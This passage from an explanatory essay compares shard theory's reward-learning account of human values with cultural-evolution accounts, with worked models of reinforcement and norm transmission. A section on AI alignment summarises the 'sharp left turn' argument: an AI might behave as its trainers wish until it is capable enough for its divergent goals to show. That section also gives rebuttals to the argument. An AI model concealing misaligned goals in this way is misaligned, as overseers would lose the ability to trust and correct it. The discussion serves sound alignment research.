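# Reward Learning and Cultural Transmission as Sources of Human Values: Shard Theory and Its Rivals

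## Two explanations of where human values come from

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how people acquire their values, proposed by the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in a series of online essays in 2022. It holds that genes build reward circuitry in the brain, not values. This circuitry reacts to events such as a sweet taste or a burn by strengthening or weakening the thoughts and actions that led to them, and a person's values develop through years of this learning. Cultural-evolution accounts, which come from anthropology, biology and psychology, hold that people get most of their values from other people. These accounts start from the fact that people in one society share values that people in another lack, and that these values outlast the people who hold them.

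A girl is born into an observant Jewish family, and nobody serves her pork. At six she knows that her family doesn't eat it. At thirty the smell of frying bacon turns her stomach, and it would even in a foreign city with nobody watching.

A shard theorist would look for the cause in her experiences. Her father frowned when she reached for a friend's ham sandwich and was pleased when she put it back. An older cousin pulled a face and called pigs filthy. Parental approval had long come with food, comfort and attention, so it had become a learned reinforcer, a signal that is rewarding because it has predicted other rewards. Each episode strengthened the thoughts that led her to refuse. After enough of them, she had what the theory calls a shard: a set of learned influences on her decisions that grew from similar past reinforcement and is most active in similar situations, such as at a buffet.

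A student of cultural evolution would point to the norm her father was enforcing. A norm is a shared rule about how one ought to act, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Rosenblum (2010) points out in *Why Do You Refuse to Eat Pork?* that Jews and gentiles were already discussing the absence of pig from the Jewish table in antiquity. The girl got the norm by cultural transmission, the passing of beliefs, skills and norms between people through imitation, teaching or other social learning. Her own history of frowns and smiles explains why she avoids whatever her father frowned at, but explaining why he frowned at ham and not at beef requires looking at people who died long before she was born.

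### Process, content and differences

Both stories about the girl can be true. They look like rivals because the phrase "where values come from" covers three separate questions.

One question is how a person acquires a value at all. One possible answer is reward, a signal that marks an outcome as good or bad for the learner. Reinforcement strengthens whatever led to a good outcome. Another possible answer is self-supervised learning, in which the learner predicts what it will see or hear next and corrects itself when it is wrong, without anyone supplying a reward or a label. For example, a child who has heard "we don't eat that" a hundred times can predict how the sentence ends. One commenter who broadly agrees with shard theory nonetheless thinks that most human value learning works roughly this way, through webs of association between words, anchored by innate drives. Shard theorists can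 accept both processes, and Pope himself describes people as learning all their lives from reward signals and from errors in sensory prediction.

The second question is about content, or why the girl has this value and not another that the same process could have installed. Experiments on disgust show how the two questions differ. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* describes one in which researchers paired pictures of meat with disgusting stimuli. Participants became less willing to eat meat, so simple association can install an aversion. The same pairing had no such effect for vegetables or drinks, probably because meat spoils and carries disease, and evolution left people ready to find it disgusting. Genes therefore supply some of the content. But this readiness covers beef and lamb as well as pork, so it does not explain why the girl is averse to pork in particular.

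It also doesn't settle how people will treat meat in general. *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* reviews historical accounts of small-scale, non-Western societies in which people ate putrid meat, including the maggots, and often preferred it that way. The paper suggests that these societies still had limits on which rotten meat or fish a person could eat. If so, people there felt disgust too, and custom strongly influenced what disgusted them.

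The remaining question is why one person holds a value when another does not. The answer depends on which people are compared. Suppose every family in a village teaches its children to avoid pork. None of the children would avoid it without that teaching, but because they all received it, it explains none of the differences between them. Those differences, such as how strongly each child recoils from pork, may owe more to temperament. Heritability, which twin studies estimate, also concerns variation within one population. If we instead compare the village with another where people raise pigs, the teaching explains nearly all of the difference.

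A little notation helps to keep the questions apart. Let *R* stand for a person's reward circuitry, *D* for everything that happens to the person, and *L* for the learning process that turns these into values, *V*:

*V* = *L*(*R*, *D*)

The process question is how *L* works. The content question is how much of the detail in *V* comes from *R* and how much from *D*. The question about differences is which of the terms on the right varies most across some group of people. Someone can hold that *L* is entirely reinforcement and also that most of the detail in *V* comes from *D*, because other people with their own norms arranged so much of what happened. The two camps would then have no disagreement on that point, since reward would explain the process and culture the content.

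There is reason to expect much of the detail to come from *D*. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on learning in the brain influenced shard theory, guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. The gap would remain even if either guess were far off. Culture doesn't necessarily fill it, because *D* includes chance personal experiences as well as inherited norms. Byrnes remarks, for example, that he would like the Charles River a bit more if he had had his first kiss there, a liking nobody would have handed down to him. How much each kind of experience contributes is an empirical question.

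### Two senses of "value"

How much reward learning and cultural transmission each contribute also depends on what counts as a value. Shard theorists use "value" in a broad sense, for any contextual influence on a person's decisions, from a taste for juice to loyalty to a friend. In the narrow sense, which is closer to ordinary speech, a value is an abstract goal or standard that a person endorses and uses to judge conduct, such as fairness or piety.

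Byrnes has complained repeatedly that shard theorists say "values" where he would say "desires". He points out that people like a certain chocolate, a certain river, a certain neighbour and thousands of other particular things, and that there obviously isn't a gene for each. If such likings count as values, the claim that values are learned is hardly controversial. In one exchange, a shard theorist described having a value against taking COVID tests, picked up after a positive result had meant isolating alone. Byrnes replied that he would call this an aversion. The shard theorist had already granted that the unusual breadth of the definition was a real drawback.

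This is a drawback because the choice of definition can decide the dispute before anyone looks at the evidence. Under the broad definition, most values are tastes, habits and attachments. Many of these are closely connected to some reward, and many are peculiar to one person, so reward learning seems to explain nearly all of them. The narrow definition leaves a short list of values such as honour, modesty and justice. People usually encounter these in words, from others who already hold them, so this definition strongly favours cultural transmission from the outset.

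The pork case shows the same tilt within a single value. *Food Neophobia and Food Disgust* lists four kinds of reasons that psychologists have identified for rejecting a food: distaste (it tastes bad), danger (it will make me ill), inappropriateness (it is not something one eats, for ideological or cultural reasons) and disgust (revulsion at what it is or where it has been). A norm against pork needs only the judgement that it is inappropriate. Aish, a Jewish educational website, quotes Rabbi Elazar ben Azariah's teaching that a person should not claim to be disgusted by pork, but should say "I want it" and abstain because God has decreed it.

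A man who lives by that teaching might sit next to the girl, now grown, and neither would eat the ham. In the narrow sense they may share one value, obedience to the law, which they got from the same tradition. In the broad sense their values differ a good deal. She has an aversion to pork, while he has an appetite for it that a stronger motive always overrides. The tradition naturally explains why they both abstain, but to explain why pork disgusts her and not him, one has to look at what happened to each of them, and perhaps at their genes.

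Preferences can also become values in the narrow sense. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin et al., 1997) argues that this happens through "moralization", its name for the process by which a morally neutral activity takes on a moral character. Its examples are meat-eating and, in America, cigarette smoking. The paper also argues that families pass on values more effectively than preferences, and that moralization makes people more likely to internalise a norm, which means coming to follow it for its own sake, even when no one is watching. If that is right, values in the narrow sense spread differently from preferences, and grouping the two together would hide that difference.

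What adults say can be enough to make children start to see an action as wrong. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) presented 7-year-olds with unfamiliar actions that harmed nobody. Children who heard adults express disgust or anger at the actions became more likely to call them wrong. Because the actions were new to them, the children are unlikely to have judged them wrong beforehand. The result is weaker evidence about how the children learned, since a child might accept an adult's word for many reasons, including having been rewarded for doing so in the past.

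### Why the question arose in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, which is difficult partly because of how the systems are made. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random and are adjusted by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error *E* on some examples, works out how the error would change if each weight *w* moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The new *w* is *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. During pretraining, the first stage, the error is the model's failure to predict the next piece of a large body of mostly human text, which is a form of self-supervised learning. In post-training, developers use chosen examples, people's preferences or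 rewards to shape how the model behaves. Nobody writes down the model's goals and inserts them at any stage, so alignment researchers are interested in any earlier case where a training process with a known target produced a mind with wants of its own.

Evolution looks like a case in which training on one goal produced others. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes two well-known statements of this argument, both from 2022, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind, including those it helps relatives leave. This produced hunger, lust and other drives that served fitness at the time. When humans later became clever enough to understand fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could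 have sex without reproducing. An AI might likewise behave as its trainers wish until it is capable enough for the difference between its goals and theirs to show. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this: failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely happened to fit the training cases. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book still uses the comparison to support the claim that "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

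Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes humanity is one learner that trained on the savannah and then met the modern world. Each person starts with a new brain and learns from birth to death, and in most species whatever an animal has learned dies with it. A forager of fifty thousand years ago and an accountant today are separate training runs of much the same system on different data. That they want different things is no more surprising than two networks differing after training on different texts. The alarming reading requires one trained system to go astray in new surroundings, and the difference between these two people is not an example of that.

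In the notation above, evolution acts on *L* and *R*, not directly on *V*, whereas gradient descent changes the model's weights themselves. Learning within one lifetime is therefore a closer human parallel to training an AI. Byrnes, who is more worried about AI than Pope is, agrees on this point. He compares the genome to the code a programmer writes for a learning system, a human life to the training run, and evolution at most to an automated search over a few settings.

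Byrnes, however, does not find the corrected comparison very reassuring. He imagines a designer, Ev, who builds humans a hundred thousand years ago, gives them sensible innate drives to make them genetically fit, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds astrology, hormonal birth control, drugs that suppress the hunger she installed, and people indoors exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen. These people all learned within a single lifetime, as Pope says, but Ev is still surprised. Pope's argument removes a bad reason for expecting trained systems to drift from their targets, but it leaves open whether someone who chooses *R* can foresee *V*, especially when the learners later change their own surroundings.

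*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a different objection, which would set evolution aside altogether. It argues that evolution is not a person and has no goals to fall short of, and that trained AI systems now provide much more direct evidence about how their training generalises. This seems right, and it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on human childhood. Still, childhood is the only known process that produces human values, which is a fair reason to study it.

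Pope's essay attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in ten thousand of what a generation learns reaches the next, he estimates, culture gathers information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He likens this inheritance to better training data for the next generation. He is writing about knowledge and skill, but people who learn from their elders how to make a bow also learn from them what not to eat, so the *D* of each generation contains the *V* of the one before.

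One reply to Pope goes further and treats culture as a second evolutionary search, which runs across many brains at once and much faster than the genetic one. On that view, the norms a child encounters have themselves been selected, and they need not suit her reward circuitry or match what her parents would have chosen. A comparison between AI training and a single human life then needs something to stand in for other people, and for a language model the obvious candidate is the pretraining text. Before any developer rewards it for anything, the model has trained on what rabbis, cooks, historians and comedians say about the ban on pork.

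## How reward shapes values in shard theory

Pope and Turner begin with a baby and a pouch of apple juice, a simpler case than the girl's refusal of pork, which involves parents, a cousin and a religious law. Their main essay, from September 2022, is based on three assumptions about the brain, which together outline *L* and *R* in the notation above.

Pope and Turner's first assumption is that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, planning and language, starts out locally random. This means that genes set its large-scale layout but not the fine wiring between neighbouring neurons, so a newborn has to learn nearly everything the cortex will later contain. Pope qualified this slightly in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. He said that genes specify some regions more closely than others and directly wire a few behaviours,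 such as the heartbeat and probably the flinch from pain. He thinks they wire hardly any behaviour into the prefrontal cortex, which is central to planning.

The second assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning on sensations from inside the body and from the outside world. This gradually builds a world model, an internal picture of where things are and what leads to what.

The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning, driven by simple innate circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. A process called credit assignment determines which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

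Pope doesn't think these assumptions cover everything. For instance, infants probably look at faces more than at other things. This tendency changes what they learn about, though it is neither reward nor prediction.

When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why anyone should believe the assumptions, Pope cited a series of essays by Byrnes and some resemblances between brains and language models. Researchers have recorded activity in the brain's language areas while people process text, and they can predict it from a language model's internal activity on the same text. The predictions are much better when the model has been trained. This is decent evidence that brains and language models end up with similar representations of language, but it has little bearing on the claim that reward builds a person's values, which the rest of the theory depends on.

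### Why genes cannot simply encode a fear of death

Most people fear death. Turner argued in July 2022 that evolution could not have wired in this fear directly.

His argument starts from an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. They can expect a capable AI to learn what a tree is, but before training they don't know which of its weights will encode the concept, so they can't write code that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The same problem arises with genes and a baby's brain. The baby's concept of death will form years after birth, somewhere in a cortex that started out random, and its encoding will differ from anyone else's. No gene can build a circuit that fires whenever she thinks about death, because the place to connect it isn't fixed in advance.

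The same goes for the thought that someone has higher status or of cheating on a partner. The senses are different because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place. Genes could therefore connect those cells to a crude detector of cute faces, and connect the detector to reward. If Turner is right, *R* can contain detectors for sugar, pain and perhaps smiles, but not for death or honour. People would then have to acquire their fear of death from simpler ingredients.

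Turner argues that people blind from birth are evidence against the objection that a concept could form in roughly the same place in everyone, because their brains divide functions among regions very differently. Blind people care about others, even though a circuit that could detect the concept of a person only where sighted people usually have it would miss it in them.

Turner first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way around the obstacle, raised this to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and cut it to 3% in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of a method his own group had developed for training AI systems. He explains in the talk *Gradient Routing* that the method sets the gradient to zero in chosen parts of a network on chosen examples, so that what the model learns about trees, for example, ends up in a few places the trainer picked.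 If genes can steer learning in the brain in a similar way, a concept might have a predictable location after all. Turner doesn't claim to know that they can. But the obstacle is the most important step in the argument against innate values, and the 2022 essays express more confidence in it than his later estimate supports.

Byrnes's cruder argument, that genes have too little room to list everything an adult wants, still holds after the revision. He compares about 25,000 human genes with perhaps 100 trillion synapses in a comment on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), which criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics. But this argument only limits how many values genes could specify, and they might still specify a few important ones.

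### From a reflex to a plan

In their juice example, Pope and Turner suppose that genes supply a circuit that gives reward when the tongue detects sugar and the body is hungry. A baby happens to grab a juice pouch in front of her and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever led to the sip. After enough repetitions, she reflexively reaches for a pouch when it is in the middle of her view, but juice behind her has no effect on what she does.

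Meanwhile, she has been building her world model through prediction, and she begins to keep track of things she can't see. One day she happens to turn around while she has some idea that there is juice behind her. She sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the grab. The next time she believes there is juice behind her, she is more likely to turn, so her belief can now prompt her to seek juice she can't see.

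In learning to predict her sensations, the baby has also learned what her own movements do. She starts to plan when she checks these predictions before moving ("if this would bring the pouch into view, do it"). Checking them leads to juice and many other rewards, so reward strengthens the habit. In time she can crawl to the kitchen, tug at an adult's trouser leg and point at the fridge to get juice.

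By then the baby has other shards as well. If juice is on her left and a friendly adult is on her right, she will reach neither if she keeps turning from one to the other, so reinforcement favours settling on one. Pope and Turner describe this choice as a kind of bidding. The juice shard makes her more likely to adopt plans that her world model predicts will end in juice, another shard does the same for plans that end in company, and she adopts the plan with the most support.

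Bidding is a metaphor, and the essay doesn't explain how the brain combines the bids. One reader noticed that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a jawless fish, in nearly the same terms. Several regions of its brain each send a signal for one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and a structure called the striatum lets only the strongest through. This makes the selection step more plausible, but it doesn't support the claim that reward builds the shards, since the lamprey may well be born with its competing behaviours.

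### Why the child wants juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that the child learns to want juice rather than reward, even though reward did all the training. When the reward arrived, she was thinking about the pouch and how to get it, not about her reward circuitry, which she doesn't know about. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that contributed to the decision, which in her case were about juice. In the interview, Pope calls reward "the chisel that shapes those values", as opposed to the thing valued.

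This would explain why few adults want an electrode in their reward circuitry. A woman who loves juice can understand that the electrode would activate the same circuit that juice does. But her world model predicts that she would drink less juice after the operation, so her juice shard weighs against it.

In well-known experiments that began in the 1950s, rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain kept pressing a lever that turned on the current, ignoring food, until they were exhausted. These results are compatible with Pope and Turner's claim, which is about animals that have never tried the lever. A rat that has pressed the lever and felt the current was busy with the lever when the reward came, so on their account it should come to want the lever.

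A commenter who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, mostly on the reward system, raised a better objection. People work out what makes them feel good. The thought "this will feel good" can then influence their decisions, and reward can strengthen it like any other thought. Booking a massage for pleasure seems to be an ordinary example. The juice argument therefore shows that a learner needn't come to want reward, and that a baby probably won't. It doesn't rule out that some adults partly do, and Pope and Turner claim only that our values don't bind entirely to reward.

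### How much each sip teaches

A standard candidate for the brain's learning rule, in both neuroscience and machine learning, is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much reward will follow from each situation *s*, and corrects the estimate as it goes:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived and *s*′ is the next situation. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, and *α* sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected. (This *V* is a forecast of reward. It is not the *V* that stood for a person's values above.)

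Let *s* be the pouch at the baby's lips, with *α* = 0.5, *r* = 1 and no later reward, so that *V*(*s*′) = 0. Her estimate of *V*(*s*) starts at 0. The first sip produces an error of 1, which raises the estimate to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises it to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. Each sip halves the gap between the estimate and the reward. If the fourth pouch is empty, the error is −0.875 and the estimate falls to about 0.44.

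The rule also applies to earlier situations, such as seeing the pouch on a table across the room. That situation brings no sugar itself, but it leads to the pouch at her lips. With *γ* = 0.9, the estimate for the distant pouch stays at 0 on the first occasion, because she doesn't yet expect anything from the pouch at her lips. On the second it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and on the third to 0.45. The sight of the pouch has started to predict reward, so an unexpected glimpse of one now produces a positive error. This is one way a learned reinforcer can form. Pope's example is a dog whose trainer always makes a certain sound before giving it a treat, until the sound itself becomes rewarding.

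Shard theory doesn't depend on this algorithm. Pope and Turner assume only that the brain somehow strengthens the thoughts that led to reward. They suspect that the basic method is crude and that people build better credit assignment on top of it. This caution protects the theory from new findings about dopamine, but it also means that the theory gives no figures for how quickly a value should form or how long it should last once the rewards stop.

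### The salt-deprived rats

An experiment that Pope described in the interview shows why a single running forecast can't fully explain behavior. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it. Under the rule above, their estimate for the sprayer was still well below zero, because nothing good had ever come out of it to raise the estimate.

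In Pope's account, which follows Byrnes's, genes supply a circuit that predicts one sensation, salt water in the mouth. During the rat's life, this circuit learns which parts of the rat's world model go with the sensation, including the sprayer. Pope calls the result a learned pointer. When the body runs short of salt, another innate circuit makes whatever the pointer points to attractive. A rat that had to discover the cure for salt deprivation by trial and error would probably die before finding it.

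Filan remarked that this sounded different from simple reinforcement. Pope thought the difference was small, because ordinary reinforcement learning favours behaviour that leads to high reward, and here the brain favours behaviour that leads to a high reading on a salt detector. He seems to understate the difference, since an animal that remembers what each thing leads to, and can reverse its attitude when its needs change, can do things that an animal with one stored score per situation cannot.

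The rats also complicate the argument about death. No gene could have specified in advance where a rat's brain would represent a laboratory sprayer, yet innate circuits came to control how the rat felt about it. They needed only a sensation to train on. Pope extends this idea to emotions, suggesting that if awe or anger has a recognisable signature in the brain, innate circuits could learn to identify its usual causes, and genes that make awe more rewarding could incline a person towards religion.

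An early reader of Turner's essay complained that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification. The evidence from rats partly supports that complaint. It leaves a narrower claim, that genes can attach wants only to concepts that reliably accompany something an innate detector can pick up. Salt easily meets that condition and anger may, but the difference between pork and beef, which matters so much to the girl's family, almost certainly doesn't.

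### Altruism, obedience and sunflowers

Pope and Turner also use the theory to explain how people respond to the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to pull a child out of a pond, but few would give the price of the suit to save a child overseas. Pope and Turner suggest that innate circuits may reward the sight of a smile. Adults then get this reward when they cheer up children or keep them safe, mostly face to face, and a shard forms around children's welfare. Because a shard is most active in situations like those that formed it, people respond far more strongly to a child they can see than to a statistic.

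Pope and Turner explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in a similar way. In the best-known version, about two thirds of the participants followed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. Pope and Turner argue that parents and teachers have rewarded nearly everyone for obeying, which builds shards for obedience and cooperation, and that a man in authority running an official procedure strongly activates these shards. Their explanation fits the result that only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

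Pope and Turner call both explanations retrodictions, since they came after the facts, and don't claim they could have predicted Milgram's figures. To show that the theory can't explain just anything, they invent a false claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They look for past rewards that could have produced such a shard, find none, and conclude that the theory correctly rules out the claim.

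The test is too easy. Pope and Turner knew that the claim was false before they looked for a reward history that would explain it, and a determined theorist could find one. The theorist could say that small children spend years looking up at adults, who reward them for doing as they're told, and that tall sunflowers partly recreate this experience and so make the obedience shard more active. This explanation is silly, but it has the same form as the one for Milgram, and the theory can't rule it out without a measure of how similar two situations are, or a record of people's rewards made before anyone knew how they would behave.

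A cultural explanation fits the facts about equally well. People condemn a man who walks past a drowning child but rarely condemn one who doesn't donate, and someone who had simply learned that norm would behave just as Pope and Turner expect. The two explanations predict different behavior in people with unusual histories. For example, if a doctor has treated children only by video link for years and has received plenty of smiles and thanks that way, shard theory predicts that distance should matter less to her than to colleagues who live under the same norms.

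David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview by another researcher in the programme, sensibly applies the theory's immediately testable predictions to AI agents trained by reinforcement, whose rewards are on record, and treats the human cases as retrodictions. Turner's group later took this approach to a maze-solving network. Pope was also modest about what the theory rules out. He told Filan that some people are evil, so a theory of human values that ruled out evil would be wrong.

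### What the authors left out

Pope and Turner acknowledged in 2022 that their essay doesn't account for moral reflection, learned reinforcers, or values that people pick up through "cultural osmosis or imitation". These are large omissions for values in the narrow sense, because most of us would first look for the source of such values in reflection and other people. The essay describes mechanisms that might support these values but doesn't show how anyone acquires them.

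In the interview, Pope filled some of the gaps. He added learned reinforcers to the account, as with the dog, and praise is an obvious candidate for one. He also said that the distinction between values and the other influences on a person's planning is partly social, because people give one another feedback about which preferences to have. As a result, a person comes to endorse some of her motives more than others. She wants to go on being a good person, but she wouldn't mind taking a pill that made a different programming language her strongest. This is a sketch of how values in the narrow sense might emerge from values in the broad sense through other people's approval, but it doesn't explain why people approve of some preferences rather than others.

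He also extended the theory to thoughts, which can both activate a shard and be influenced by one. For example, a person might have a shard that steers her thoughts elsewhere when she notices herself thinking rudely, though nobody sees or rewards the change. Byrnes calls this kind of reinforcement learning (RL) "RL on thoughts".

That extension matters for an objection that a cognitive science graduate raised in 2024. The critic granted that conditioning, in which people come to want the things that accompany rewards, depends on context much as shard theory describes. But conditioning is only one way people learn. They also store facts they can put into words, choose what to attend to based on their goals, and make plans that override a conditioned pull. A man who reaches for a carton of juice in an office fridge may stop when he remembers that it belongs to a colleague. The critic argued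 that a theory that builds up from reward leaves out this top-down influence.

Pope had already discussed a similar case in 2023, that of people who hide their biscuits from themselves. This makes sense if seeing a biscuit activates one set of shards and calm reflection activates another, since a person reflecting calmly can hide the biscuits to keep the first set from becoming active. Someone with one fixed set of priorities would have little reason to hide them, because they could simply weigh biscuits against fitness each time. The man at the fridge would have a shard for respecting other people's property, which becomes active when he remembers whose carton it is.

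The theory has room for top-down control, but it is less clear whether the theory explains it. Filan offered himself as a test case, since he is a vegan who turns down dishes on a menu because of an abstract moral view. Pope replied that this was unusual, and that people tend to have a learned preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend moral concern from humans to animals, though he said he wasn't certain of this. Nobody has identified the rewards that would produce such a preference. And if any chain of reasoning can count as shards acting on shards, it is hard to say what kind of deliberation would be evidence against the theory.

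The critic's more serious objection, made in passing, was that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. The man at the fridge learned the idea of property from other people, just as most people on a diet learned from others that sugar is bad for them. Pope's shards for reflection need such concepts to work on, but the 2022 essay set aside how people acquire them.

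Neither Pope nor Turner seems to have returned to this. They published the theory on the forum LessWrong, whose list of posts about it, *Shard Theory*, was last edited in January 2026. The latest entry there from either of them on how people form values is Pope's 2023 interview. Turner still leads a research group called Team Shard, but its recent work is on training AI systems. In a 2025 exchange about that work, he said he and Pope deserved credit for stressing that what an AI system learns from a reward depends on why it took the rewarded action. Another researcher replied that people had widely discussed AI systems behaving well for bad reasons before 2022, and credited shard theory with drawing attention to such systems' messy habits and the order in which they have their experiences.

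## How cultural evolution accounts explain the content of values

Pope and Turner's 2022 essay left out what people learn from one another, which a group of anthropologists and biologists had been studying since the 1970s. These researchers ask why more or fewer people in a population hold a norm from one generation to the next, whereas shard theory focuses on how a child's values develop.

The best-known version of this approach comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and later Joseph Henrich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) quotes Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from others "through teaching, imitation, and other forms of social learning". On this account, people differ in the norms they hold, and learners copy selectively. Norms that learners tend to copy become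 more common while others disappear, so a child who grows up in an old society encounters only the norms that have lasted.

These accounts are compatible with reinforcement. Henrich counts any learning that other people influence as social learning, so social learning overlaps with what a person learns alone. The baby with the juice pouch found out for herself that juice is sweet, but other people bred the apples and filled the fridge. In the notation used earlier, cultural evolution is mainly a theory of *D* and why it differs between societies.

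### Whom learners copy

A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some people or some variants over others. Learners with a prestige bias copy people others admire and may pick up a great hunter's prayers along with his way of making arrows. Learners with a conformist bias copy the majority.

Other biases depend on the content. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas in which participants favoured disgusting content both when choosing stories to read and when retelling them. If this holds outside the laboratory, a story about filthy pigs has an advantage over a story about clean ones, whoever tells it.

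Boyd and Richerson's model of conformist copying shows how much a small bias can do. Suppose a share *p* of adults avoid pork, and each child observes three adults at random. If all three do the same thing, the child does it too. If two of the three avoid pork, an unbiased child avoids it with probability 2/3. As *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* sets out, a conformist child avoids it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* now stands for the strength of the bias, between 0 and 1. Averaging over all the possible trios gives the change in one generation:

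Δ*p* = *D* · *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

With *D* = 0.3, a norm that 60% of adults hold gains 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, or 1.44 percentage points, in the first generation. A norm that 40% hold loses the same amount. The gains grow at first, and if nothing else interferes, the majority norm passes 90% in the thirteenth generation. Two villages that start at 60% and 40% therefore end up with opposite customs, even though their children learn in the same way.

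Conformity makes a common trait more common only if learners copy the majority disproportionately. If children copy a 60% majority exactly 60% of the time, the shares don't change. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows, with a slightly different formula, that even weak conformity eventually spreads the more common trait to everyone. Henrich and Boyd also found that conformity can keep a norm common even when learners often misread what others believe, because the next learners lean towards the majority again. This may help explain how a norm outlives its holders even though no child learns it perfectly.

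The model has gaps even as an account of who copies whom. A norm that only one family holds always loses followers under the model, so conformity can preserve a norm but can't start one. *Conformity in mate choice, the overlooked social component of animal and human culture* points out that people can be much better at spotting a narrow majority than a child who sees only three adults. A village where everyone avoids pork is also poor evidence that its children are conformists because, as another paper's title states, *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*.

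The model also leaves out motivation. A woman who finds bacon sickening and a man who wants it but abstains both count towards *p*. The model doesn't explain why a child cares what most adults do, either. She may assume that they know something she doesn't. A shard theorist would suspect that fitting in has brought her approval.

### How minorities keep their values

With conformist copying alone, most minorities would lose their customs, yet ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York have kept theirs for generations. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) explain such cases by parents' efforts to pass on their preferences. They assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences. An ultra-Orthodox father, for example, would think his daughter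 worse off for eating pork even if she enjoyed it.

In the simplest version, parents pass on their trait directly with probability *d*. If they fail, the child copies an adult at random from the wider society, where a share *q* of people have the trait. Economists call the first route vertical transmission and the second oblique. The chance that the child ends up like her parents is:

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

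With *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without any effort from her parents it would be 0.2. Parents in the other 80% who make the same effort only raise their chance from 0.8 to 0.9, because their children would usually have picked up the majority's values from society anyway. Minority parents therefore have more reason to try. If they manage *d* = 0.5 while majority parents manage 0.3, the minority's share grows by *q*(1 − *q*)(0.5 − 0.3), from 20% to 23.2% in one generation. As the minority grows, its parents need to make less effort, and the population settles into a lasting mixture.

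This explains why the father makes the effort but not how it affects his daughter, because *d* combines his frowns, his praise, the stories he tells and the school he picks. The model gives motives only to the parents. The child either acquires the trait or doesn't, so a daughter who obeys only until she leaves home could look like a success.

### Why people might come to want what their group prescribes

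In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2003) tries to explain how a norm could become something a person wants. He starts from the economists' idea of an objective function, which ranks the outcomes a person acts to bring about, and argues that the human one is "socially programmable". When people internalise a norm of honesty, they tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, and feel guilt or shame when they lie.

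Gintis explains why evolution would allow people to value norms for their own sake, even though someone who obeyed norms only when it suited her would seem to do better than someone who couldn't help obeying. He argues that people pursue their evolved wants, not genetic fitness, and that those wants stop serving fitness when culture changes people's surroundings faster than genes can adapt. A farmer with only innate wants might eat her seed corn in a hungry winter. She could save it for planting, as her neighbour does, but she doesn't want to. The neighbour has come to value thrift for its own sake, so she plants her corn and raises more children.

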